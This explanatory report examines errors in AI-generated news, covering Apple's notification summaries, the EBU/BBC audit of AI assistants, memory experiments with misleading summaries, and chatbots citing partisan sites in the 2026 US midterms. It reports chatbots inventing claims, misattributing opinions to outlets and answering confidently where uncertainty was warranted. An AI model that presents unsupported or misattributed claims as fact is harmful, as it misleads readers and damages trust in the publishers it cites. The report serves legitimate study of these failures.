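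Apple brought the news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), users now choose separately whether to have summaries for news apps, and each news summary is in italics with the note "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Apple also said it had fixed problems that could cause confusion with headlines. People who turn on the news summaries see a red warning, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

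These changes make the summaries easier to recognize, but not necessarily more accurate. Soon after the feature returned, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported strange new summaries. The finished version of iOS 26 kept the feature, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*. People with a compatible iPhone can therefore once again choose to get AI summaries of news alerts.

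### Headlines shortened a second time

Apple says the feature summarizes "long or stacked notifications". If three alerts from one app are waiting, the phone condenses their preview text and puts the summary on top of the stack, as iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac* explains. In a news app, the preview is typically a headline or a sentence that an editor has already condensed from an article. The phone shortens that text further without using the article itself.

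Suppose the Harwick Courier sends three alerts in one morning:

- Transit chief urged to resign over unpublished road accounts
- Bus ridership up 12%, though rail closure may be a factor
- Council to vote Thursday on ending free buses

A bad summary might read, "Transit chief resigns; free buses lift ridership 12%; council ends free buses". It uses 12 words instead of 28, and all three claims go beyond the alerts. It keeps the topics but drops "urged to", "may be" and "to vote", the words that tell readers how far each matter has progressed and how certain it is.

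At least three of the real errors fit this pattern, in which a summary reported a step toward an event as the event itself. The summaries turned an arrest warrant into an arrest, a semi-final win into the title, and nominations into confirmations. Political news may be especially vulnerable because so much of it, including news of nominations, charges, bills and opinion polls, is about outcomes that may or may not happen. A few small words in the headline separate the possible outcome from an actual one.

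The Nadal summary contained a different kind of error: it attached a famous name to a story about another player. A full article would normally have repeated that player's name and included details that didn't fit Nadal, but a one-line alert gives a model little context for interpreting the story correctly.

The model's size may also have contributed. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that it has roughly three billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. That is small enough to run on the phone. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still have only the alerts to work from. Even when the assistants had the whole page, in the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, one in ten of the closely checked summaries contained an invented claim.

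The same model can also slant a story without getting any fact wrong. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics used Apple's interface for app developers to have the model summarize 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was white, 64% when the person was Black, and more than 80% when the person was Hispanic or Asian. If the model summarized real crime reports in the same way, readers would learn a suspect's ethnicity more often when the suspect belonged to a minority. But the test did not use real stories or real news alerts.

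### An error with the BBC's logo on it

Unlike a slanted summary, which changes how readers see an event, a false alert changes what they think has happened. Readers of the neutralized Harwick column still know that there is a vote on Thursday, but readers of the false alert think the council has already voted, so a supporter of free buses might skip the meeting.

Factual errors are easier to discover than a slant, because later reports contradict them. Someone who read that Israel's prime minister was under arrest would probably have learned the truth as soon as they looked at any other news. The errors also didn't consistently favor one side. "Pete Hegseth fired" might have pleased Trump's opponents, while "Marco Rubio confirmed" would have suited his supporters. So the alerts were less likely than a default political lean to push many people's opinions in one direction, but a single alert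 could badly mislead a reader for a few hours.

Two features of the alerts make that more likely. One is that people looking at a locked phone see only the summary unless they tap it to open the original alerts, whereas browser and search summaries appear with the article or a link to it. iDownloadBlog's writer found most of the summaries inaccurate and so always opened the originals. Someone who glances at the screen and puts the phone away has no reason to think the summary needs checking.

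The publisher's name also made the false summaries more believable, especially if the outlet had a record of being careful. The summaries appeared to come from the news organizations' own apps, with the false headlines next to their logos. A small icon marked them as summaries, but readers had to know what it meant. People who trust the BBC have good reason to believe a surprising alert from it, because its editors check its alerts, but in this case the editors had approved a different text from the one Apple displayed.

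A reader who later learns that Mangione had not shot himself may blame the BBC for the error. Bright and several press groups warned that such errors could reduce trust in the news media, which is a political effect even if nobody's view of a party changes. The BBC could neither see the summaries on people's phones nor correct them. Apple did at least add a note in iOS 26 telling readers that the words are not the publisher's.

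None of this shows that the alerts changed anyone's opinion or reduced anyone's trust. No experiment has tested the alerts, and there are no figures for how many people saw each one. The closest evidence comes from research on memory.

### What a wrong summary does to memory

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether errors in an AI summary can change what people remember of an event they have seen. The event was a traffic accident in an animated video, with no political content. A red car approaches an intersection, turns and hits a pedestrian. The car faces a stop sign in one version of the video and a yield sign in the other.

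The method follows 1978 experiments by Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns. They showed people slides of a similar accident, gave some of them false information about a sign in the slides, and found that those people remembered the sign less accurately. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect.

In the new experiment, participants watched one of the videos and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary of it that named either the right sign or the wrong one. They then took a memory test of 12 two-choice questions. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that among the 328 people who passed the attention checks, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Guessing would have produced about 50%.

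If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.836 × 0.164 / 164 + 0.448 × 0.552 / 164) ≈ 0.095,

so the true gap is probably between 29 and 48 percentage points. That is much larger than the shifts of a few points that one-sided summaries produced in people's opinions. But few people care whether a cartoon car passed a stop sign or a yield sign, so they have little reason to resist a correction.

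An accurate summary probably helped people remember the sign, so the gap includes that benefit as well as the harm from the misleading one. Suppose 70% would have been right without reading anything. The misleading summary would then have lowered that figure by about 25 points, and the accurate one would have raised it by about 14. Some participants may also never have noticed the sign and simply believed what they read, so they had no memory of it for the summary to replace. Participants did remember the scene in general, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or by night.

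The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), neither this nor participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it made a difference to the errors. Apple's new label may therefore protect the BBC's reputation more than it protects readers from believing a mistake.

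In a separate part of the study, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older, low-cost model, wrote 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 of them left out the collision. The memory experiment didn't test whether such omissions change memories, only whether sign errors that the researchers had edited into the summaries do. Describing a video is a different task from shortening text, so this omission rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of news alerts.

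People who read a false alert are more vulnerable than these participants in one way, because they didn't see the event and have no memory of it to check the alert against. In other ways they are less vulnerable. They usually glance at a few words rather than read a summary of several hundred, may find the claim implausible, and will probably see other reports. The participants read the summary right before the test, and Loftus and colleagues' results suggest that misinformation has a stronger effect then than just after the event. How long the error would have lasted is unknown, but Ecker's headline experiments suggest that people don't always correct a first impression even when they have the facts.

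Another experiment used news-like articles, one of them about elections in Thailand. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes how 180 people read an article and were then randomly split into five groups. Two groups read an AI summary, either honest or misleading, two discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and one did neither. People given misleading summaries or chats remembered less of the true information and were less confident in what they did remember, according to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie it can make you believe it*. Only 12 people in each group had read about the Thai elections, too few to show whether the effect differs for political news.

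Both experiments tested what people remembered and did not measure their opinions of the people in the news. Someone who wrongly believes that the Senate has confirmed Marco Rubio may think no better or worse of him. A false report of a crime, a resignation or an arrest is more likely to affect how people judge a politician, but neither experiment included one.

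## The European broadcasters' audit of AI assistants

While Apple's phones only had to shorten alerts that editors had already written, a chatbot that answers a question about the news has to find articles and choose which to rely on. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized one of the largest tests of how well chatbots do this and published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

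The answers date from May and June 2025, and the companies have released newer models since. The EBU's press release for the audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), called for the research to continue on a rolling basis. But the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

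### Thirty questions and 271 journalists

The broadcasters chose 30 questions that people had searched for, such as "What did Marine Le Pen do?" and "Can Trump run for a third term?" They didn't pick questions to trip up the chatbots. Each broadcaster asked all 30 in the free version of each chatbot and added an instruction to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their websites lifted the blocks during the test.

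This produced 2,709 answers, which 271 journalists rated without knowing which chatbot had written them. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations;
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims;
- whether the answer separates opinion from fact;
- editorialization, meaning opinions that the chatbot adds and that readers could attribute to the broadcaster;
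- context, meaning whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer.

A problem counted as significant if it made a material difference, for example if an error could seriously mislead a reader. Counting minor problems as well, 81% of answers had at least one problem.

Journalists are well placed to spot a misleading answer, but their employers compete with chatbots for readers and so have an interest in the result. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU and BBC acknowledge that differences in judgment probably explain part of this gap. Project teams rechecked every significant problem, which should have removed false alarms but could not catch problems the first journalist had missed.

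### Gemini's missing sources

The table shows the share of answers with significant problems. The columns for facts, quotations and context come from the audit's published counts. The quotations column covers only answers that contained quotations.

| Chatbot | Any problem | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
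| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

About 20% of answers had a significant accuracy problem, counting errors in both facts and quotations, and the rate differed little between the chatbots. Gemini's poor overall result comes almost entirely from sourcing. It got facts wrong no more often than the others, but 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" above five links to other websites. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind would fall from 45% to about 34%.

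The broadcasters' instruction may have increased the number of false attributions. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini responded to "use CBC News sources" by mentioning CBC without using its articles. Few ordinary users add such an instruction, so they may see fewer false attributions. A missing link still makes an answer harder for them to check.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison over time. The share of BBC answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It may partly reflect that the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for chatbots. But the first round used paid versions of three of the chatbots and the second used only free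 ones, which may hide some of the progress. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 times they were asked a question, counting both the 30 shared questions and the extra ones that some broadcasters added. One BBC journalist noted that an answer gave an explanation where a good reporter would have said that nobody knows yet. OpenAI researchers, cited by the EBU and BBC, attribute this to the usual tests of language models, which give credit for a lucky guess but none for admitting uncertainty.

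### Orbán, tariffs and the climate

Political questions were among the hardest. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem other than sourcing, as did 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", about Hungary's then prime minister, and 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup.

In reply to the Orbán question, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics who say Orbán has undermined democracy. SVT had reported such criticism but not made it. An Orbán supporter who read the answer could reasonably conclude that SVT takes sides. ChatGPT cited an article by the Swiss broadcaster SRF for the claim that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about Hungary, although the article said the EU was reluctant to criticize the country.

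When asked how Trump calculated his tariffs, Copilot erred in his favor by repeating the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had disputed it. The Harwick summary made the same mistake when it presented a councillor's accusation as fact. ChatGPT's error on the tariff question favored Trump's opponents. It called his methods "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. The audit did not count which side the errors favored overall, so it can't show whether the chatbots had a political lean.

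A missing detail can distort an answer just as much, even when the numbers in it are correct. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those, or 86%.

The EBU and BBC also raise the possibility that people in different countries get different accounts of the same event. Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT about the trade war and got the answer that it mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity and got the answer that it mainly targeted the European Union. Because the answers came from different assistants, the difference may have nothing to do with location or language.

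### Six chatbots on the day's news

Newer chatbots did well on a narrower task. From February 9 to 22, 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on facts from BBC stories published within the previous day. The questions were in six languages, and each had five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer 95.6% of the time, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0%.

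Real users don't get five answer options. When the researchers removed the options on one day in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

The researchers also sorted 1,497 errors by cause. In 39% of them the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a source on the right topic but with different details. One BBC Hindi story, for example, said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered from English pages that put the figure at 10% to 12%. Chatbots misread a correct source in only 49 of 12,600 answers. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, and chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

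The chatbots were far less accurate when a question contained a false detail. Suzgun and colleagues altered facts in questions about US and Canadian news and gave them to four of the chatbots. Accuracy fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%, with GPT-5 lowest. One question asked how much of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's presidency, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The 53% figure in the BBC article came from another group, the Center for Progressive Reform, so a chatbot that answered "53%" would have credited it to the wrong organization. The researchers wrote these questions to be misleading, so the results show how chatbots can fail rather than how often they do in ordinary use. But people do misremember who said what, and a reply that accepts the mistake will seem to confirm it.

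The study also suggests that one of Gemini's worst faults, leaving out links, has become less common. Gemini 3 Flash gave at least one link in 98% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in 85%, compared with 58% of Gemini's answers to the broadcasters. However, Suzgun and colleagues explicitly asked for sources, and a linked page may not support the answer.

### Why the error rates differ

The browser audit reported that articles supported 82.8% of the sentences in AI summaries, while the European broadcasters' audit found significant problems in 45% of answers. The first result looks much better largely because it counts sentences rather than whole answers. In a study of Google's AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims. But an overview contained about 13 claims on average, and only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim.

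| What was tested | What counts as a fault | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Browser summaries, by sentence | Any detail the article doesn't support | 17.2% |
| Browser summaries, whole | At least one such sentence | 73.5% |
| Google AI Overviews, by claim | No support in the cited pages | 11.0% |
| Google AI Overviews, whole | At least one such claim | 58.1% |
| Broadcasters' audit, whole answers | At least one significant problem | 45% |
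| Broadcasters' audit, whole answers | Any problem | 81% |
| Six chatbots on same-day news | Wrong choice among five options | 11.9% |

If unsupported claims were spread randomly across Google's overviews, only about 22% of the overviews would have none (0.89¹³). The real share is almost twice as high, so the unsupported claims must be concentrated in some of the overviews. A person who reads one overview may therefore see none or several.

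The 11.0% figure is also probably too high, because Xu and colleagues did not read social media pages that the overviews cited, and those pages may have contained some of the missing support. If they contained all of it, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Political overviews did better than most, with support for 93.7% of their claims.

The tasks also differ. A browser starts with the right article open, so it can't choose a bad source. The broadcasters' journalists judged the assistants' choice of sources, and sourcing was the most common problem they found. They also judged whether answers were true when given. Copilot told the BBC's testers that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. The broadcasters counted this as an error because the article was out of date, but the browser audit would have marked it correct because the article supports it.

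These differences make it impossible to rank the products by their error rates. In a fair comparison, the same people would judge how browsers, search engines and chatbots all handled the same stories.

### Blame for other people's errors

Publishers complain that AI companies take their readers and then damage their reputation, as Ponsford (2025) reports in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*. The evidence supports some parts of this complaint more strongly than others.

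Of the chatbot answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% had a significant inaccuracy in what they took from it. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from one of the station's satirical programs as evidence, and readers had no way of knowing that the source was a comedy segment.

Outlets may lose trust as a result, but this is less certain. In a BBC survey published with the audit, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Respondents were predicting their own reactions, and nobody has measured how trust changes after a real error. But more than a third also said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. These people may blame the outlet first when a summary is wrong.

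As with Apple's alerts, an outlet's name may also make an AI answer more convincing. People trust AI answers only as much as the news brands they cite, according to a survey described in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026).

The EBU's media director, Jean Philip De Tender, warns in The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* that people who don't know what to trust end up trusting nothing, which can discourage them from taking part in democracy. Overall trust in news has fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015, according to Reuters Institute figures reported by Advanced Television. But only 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, so chatbots are unlikely to be the main cause of the decline.

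Opinion presented as fact is a more direct political risk. The journalists found this to be a significant problem in 6% of answers. In an answer to Czech Radio, for example, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, which was an opinion the politician Alexandr Vondra gave in an interview. In 6% of the answers that used a broadcaster's content, the chatbots also added opinions that were not in that content. The audit did not test whether any of this changed readers' views. The one-sided search summaries discussed earlier did change attitudes, but researchers had slanted those on purpose.

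### Lost readers and a few shared filters

Researchers have measured part of the loss of readers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Google's overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% on the searches where they appeared. Another study, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that the overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

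Publishers' own figures are weaker evidence, because readership can fall for many reasons. The Financial Times reported a drop of 25% to 30% in readers arriving from search. A survey of premium publishers found a median fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier.

News executives expect to lose about 43% of their Google search traffic over three years, according to a Reuters Institute survey that Suzgun and colleagues cite. At their current frequency, Google's overviews alone would not cause such a large loss. If they appear on 42% of everyday searches and cut clicks on those searches by 38%, publishers lose about 16% of their clicks from search (0.42 × 0.38). On trending political searches, where overviews appear 7.5% of the time, the loss is about 3%. Both estimates assume that searches with and without an overview would otherwise lead to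 the same number of clicks. For the executives to be right, overviews would have to become much more common, or many people would have to leave search for chatbots.

Lost visits cost publishers money. At least half of the pages the overviews cited carried display advertising, but only 37% did for political searches. Xu and colleagues predict a vicious circle in which publishers with less income produce less original reporting, so the overviews have to rely on worse sources and become less accurate. No study has yet shown this.

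Another concern is that a few companies' models will determine what people learn from thousands of outlets. The evidence so far is mixed. Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering the same questions drew on quite different sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude never. So a person's choice of chatbot partly determines whose reporting they get, and they may not know it.

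Google's overviews also depended less on a few websites than its ordinary results did. The five most common sites received 20% of the citations in overviews, compared with 47% of the links on the first page of results. The concern remains, because one model still selects the facts and writes every overview.

### What publishers want and what the law requires

The EBU and BBC make four demands:

1. AI companies should reduce errors quickly and regularly publish their error rates for each language and country.
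2. Publishers should control whether and how chatbots use their content, and chatbots should show prominent links to the original in an agreed format.
3. Regulators should hold AI companies to account and consider how to make public broadcasters' news easier to find in chatbots.
4. Companies should do more to warn users about errors, and broadcasters should help people understand what chatbots can't do.

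The broadcasters published a guide that describes what a good answer from an AI assistant looks like and lists the kinds of errors to fix. Making public broadcasters' news more prominent may be good for readers, but it would also benefit the organizations that ran the audit. Regulators would need to decide which outlets deserve that advantage over others.

More control for publishers could also make answers worse. If an outlet blocks a chatbot, the chatbot has to get the same news elsewhere. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions, and 58% were from Wikipedia. The EBU and BBC suggest this may be because CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI over its use of their work. Yet Claude got about 90% of the questions on BBC stories right without citing the BBC, so other sources often have the same facts. Blocking probably does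 the most harm to answers about local and exclusive stories, which few other outlets cover.

European law now deals with labels more than with accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marking. None of these duties requires a summary to be accurate or to keep an article's stance. In the experiments described earlier, a plain AI label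 did little to reduce a text's influence.

Competition regulators have focused on publishers' control over how Google uses their content. When Xu and colleagues collected their data in spring 2026, a publisher could keep its pages out of Google's AI Overviews only by using settings that also affected how they appeared in ordinary search, which left outlets that depend on Google for readers with little real choice. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content in its AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers refuse the use of their content in AI Overviews.

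The AI companies have mostly responded in general terms. Reuters' coverage of the audit quoted their earlier statements. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce invented claims, and Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini. Perplexity advertised 93.9% factual accuracy for one of its research modes. A high accuracy rate doesn't resolve the broadcasters' main complaint, because an answer can get every fact right and still attribute an opinion to an outlet that never expressed it.

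Google says that top web results back up its AI overviews and that the overviews generally don't invent things as other AI systems do. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. Most claims matched the cited pages, and political overviews were among the most reliable. But about 30% of the websites cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, so readers who scrolled down to check an overview would often not find its sources there.

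## Chatbot answers during the 2026 US midterm campaign

European journalists who audited AI assistants in 2025 found poor sourcing more often than any other fault. During the campaign for the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, chatbots also found some pages from political groups posing as local newspapers. A chatbot can mislead a voter even when it summarizes such a page accurately, because the page itself is slanted.

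### Campaign groups that publish local news

The New York Sun's *Democrats Fire Up ‘Fake News’ Websites to Sway Battleground State Voters* explains that media critics call these sites "pink slime", after a meat by-product that producers add to beef to make it seem better than it is. Supporters of both parties fund them. The Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news* found that most of the sites lack local reporting. The vast majority belonged to one network, Metric Media, which had more than 1,100 sites and ties to conservative and pro-business groups.

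Several newer sites targeted the 2026 Senate races. *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites* (Legum, 2026) identified six that belong to One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the Senate Republicans' campaign fund and doesn't have to name its donors. One Nation spent at least $198,900 on Facebook and other Meta platforms to promote them. In Ohio, NorthStar Civic Media promises "independent local reporting", but its founder worked on Democratic campaigns. Democratic funders spent more than a million dollars on Meta ads for one of its sites, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan*.

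Each political side had a news site in Alaska. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that One Nation ran The Alaska Navigator and American Independent Media ran The Alaska Independent. The New York Sun traces the incorporation of American Independent Media to a law firm run by a Democratic election lawyer. The Juneau Independent, a separate local outlet, told its readers that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

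In June, The Alaska Navigator reported that Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator in a close race, "is leading efforts to combat fentanyl trafficking". Its only evidence was Sullivan's vote for a law that 84 senators supported. According to Legum, Sullivan did not sponsor the bill and was not among its 16 original co-sponsors.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot what Sullivan has done about fentanyl, and it answers that the senator is leading efforts against trafficking, according to The Alaska Navigator. This answer would pass the usual accuracy tests because it is faithful to the article and names its source, but the voter would mistake a campaign message for a local newspaper's judgment. The Navigator names its owner in small, faint type at the bottom of its website, where someone who reads only the chatbot's answer won't see it.

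### NewsGuard's audit of seven chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tested how often chatbots cite partisan ones. Two of its analysts published the results in Politico's magazine on September 25, 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their article at length. The analysts picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote questions about candidates and issues that these sites had recently covered. They collected 168 answers, 24 from each of seven chatbots.

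Of these answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

| Chatbot | Share of answers citing a partisan site | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 of 24 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 of 24 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 of 24 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 of 24 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 of 24 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 of 24 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 of 24 |
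| All seven | 48.2% | 81 of 168 |

With so few answers per chatbot, the ranking is rough. Copilot and Gemini, for instance, differ by only three answers. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the wide gap between ChatGPT and Grok.

Only one of the 81 answers told the reader that a site it cited was partisan. Thirteen answers named only partisan sites as sources in the text itself, although they included other links in a list at the end.

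Left-leaning sites appeared in 61 answers and right-leaning ones in 20. NewsGuard's analysts think this has more to do with how much the sites publish than with any bias in the chatbots, because the left-leaning sites posted far more often. That explanation suggests that the chatbots weren't favoring a party, but also that a group may be able to get more citations by publishing more. The two figures add up to exactly 81, so no answer seems to have cited lookalike sites from both sides.

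The share would probably be lower than 48.2% for questions collected from ordinary voters, because NewsGuard started from stories that the partisan sites had covered. If few other outlets have written about a topic, a search on it is likely to turn up the partisan page. The audit also counted citations rather than slanted answers, and citing a partisan site for a fact such as a candidate's age does voters little harm.

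NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that displays its ratings next to the sources in ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Novaknown, and Politico did not repeat the test independently. In June 2026 NewsGuard (2026) also launched a rival news chatbot, at $6 a month, that draws only on 12,000 sources it considers reliable. A high rate of bad citations helps sell both products. Anyone could check the count by repeating the questions, so the commercial interest matters more for the choice of sites and questions, which largely determined how high the count could go.

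### From a voter's question to a list of sources

*Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced how sites ended up in the answers, something NewsGuard did not record. Miyazaki and Thompson asked five AI models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the 18 days up to and including Election Day. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five per model for each race and day.

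A model's training ends well before an election, so it has to look up anything recent. It produces an answer in five steps:

1. The model draws on its training for background, such as how elections work and who the main politicians are.
2. It writes web searches to fill the gaps.
3. A search tool returns a list of pages.
4. The model reads pages from the list and keeps a handful.
5. It writes the answer and cites the pages it kept.

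Slant can enter at every step, including through what a model learns in training. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government more positively when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, which supply much of what a model can learn in that language.

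A chatbot's searches determine what kind of answer it can give. Claude looked up polling for 30% of its answers but the candidates' positions for just 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely checked the polls and concentrated on the candidates' positions, while Grok searched for nearly everything. These differences are a form of framing, though they don't favor a party. Voters are more likely to learn who is ahead if they ask Claude, and what the candidates want to do if they ask Gemini.

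Campaigns have noticed that search results depend on what other people have published. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes the case of Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots gave only basic facts about Lloyd and missed the campaign's focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published a page of questions and answers on the campaign website, the chatbots connected the candidate's personal history to those policy goals. This may well have left voters better informed, although the information came from the candidate.

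The Ballot Brief, an election site, uses the same method on a larger scale. One man built it with AI to influence chatbots' answers, according to *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026). Werdmuller quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but in the Post's second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. A chatbot that cites reliable sources at first may therefore not keep doing so.

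The models also differed in which pages they cited. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's citations went to news sites, with Wikipedia and polls making up much of the rest, and it almost never cited campaign or government sites. The news outlet cited most often was the Associated Press for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on election results, more often than any website that averages polls.

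Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. Suzgun and colleagues found a similar split in chatbots' use of the BBC. This variety makes it harder for one slanted site to reach everyone, but two voters who ask the same question can get answers based on almost entirely different evidence.

In the last step, the model writes the summary and may present a claim as fact or leave out who made it. A campaign website is as partisan as The Alaska Navigator, but readers can usually recognize it by its address. They lose that cue if GPT writes that a candidate "supports small businesses" without naming the candidate's own site as the source.

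Miyazaki and Thompson give a less alarming picture than NewsGuard, mainly because they asked about Senate races, which all have official pages and some established news coverage for a model to find. NewsGuard asked about subjects the partisan sites had chosen to cover. The danger is probably greatest where few other pages exist, as in a race for a state legislature or a dispute over bus fares in a town like Harwick.

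An earlier experiment on Japan's snap election also found problems with sources. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, describes how three AI systems gave voting advice in Japanese to 36,300 invented voters. It concludes that the systems relied on a distorted selection of information and lacked the confidence to correct for it. The researchers had expected more problems outside the US, where AI companies know less about local politics and have fewer ties to publishers.

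### False stories from abroad

Chatbots did better when the bad sources came from foreign governments. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested them on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they wrote one neutral question asking whether it had happened and one that assumed it was true. They put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. NPR analyzed the results using NewsGuard's fact-checks.

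An answer counted as a successful debunking only if it rejected the falsehood at the start, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met all three criteria about three-quarters of the time. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the question's premise was false.

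To compare AI answers with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an AI answer failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The standard is lenient to both search results and AI answers, because a single sound link or caution is enough to pass, even if the user never opens the link or reads as far as the caution.

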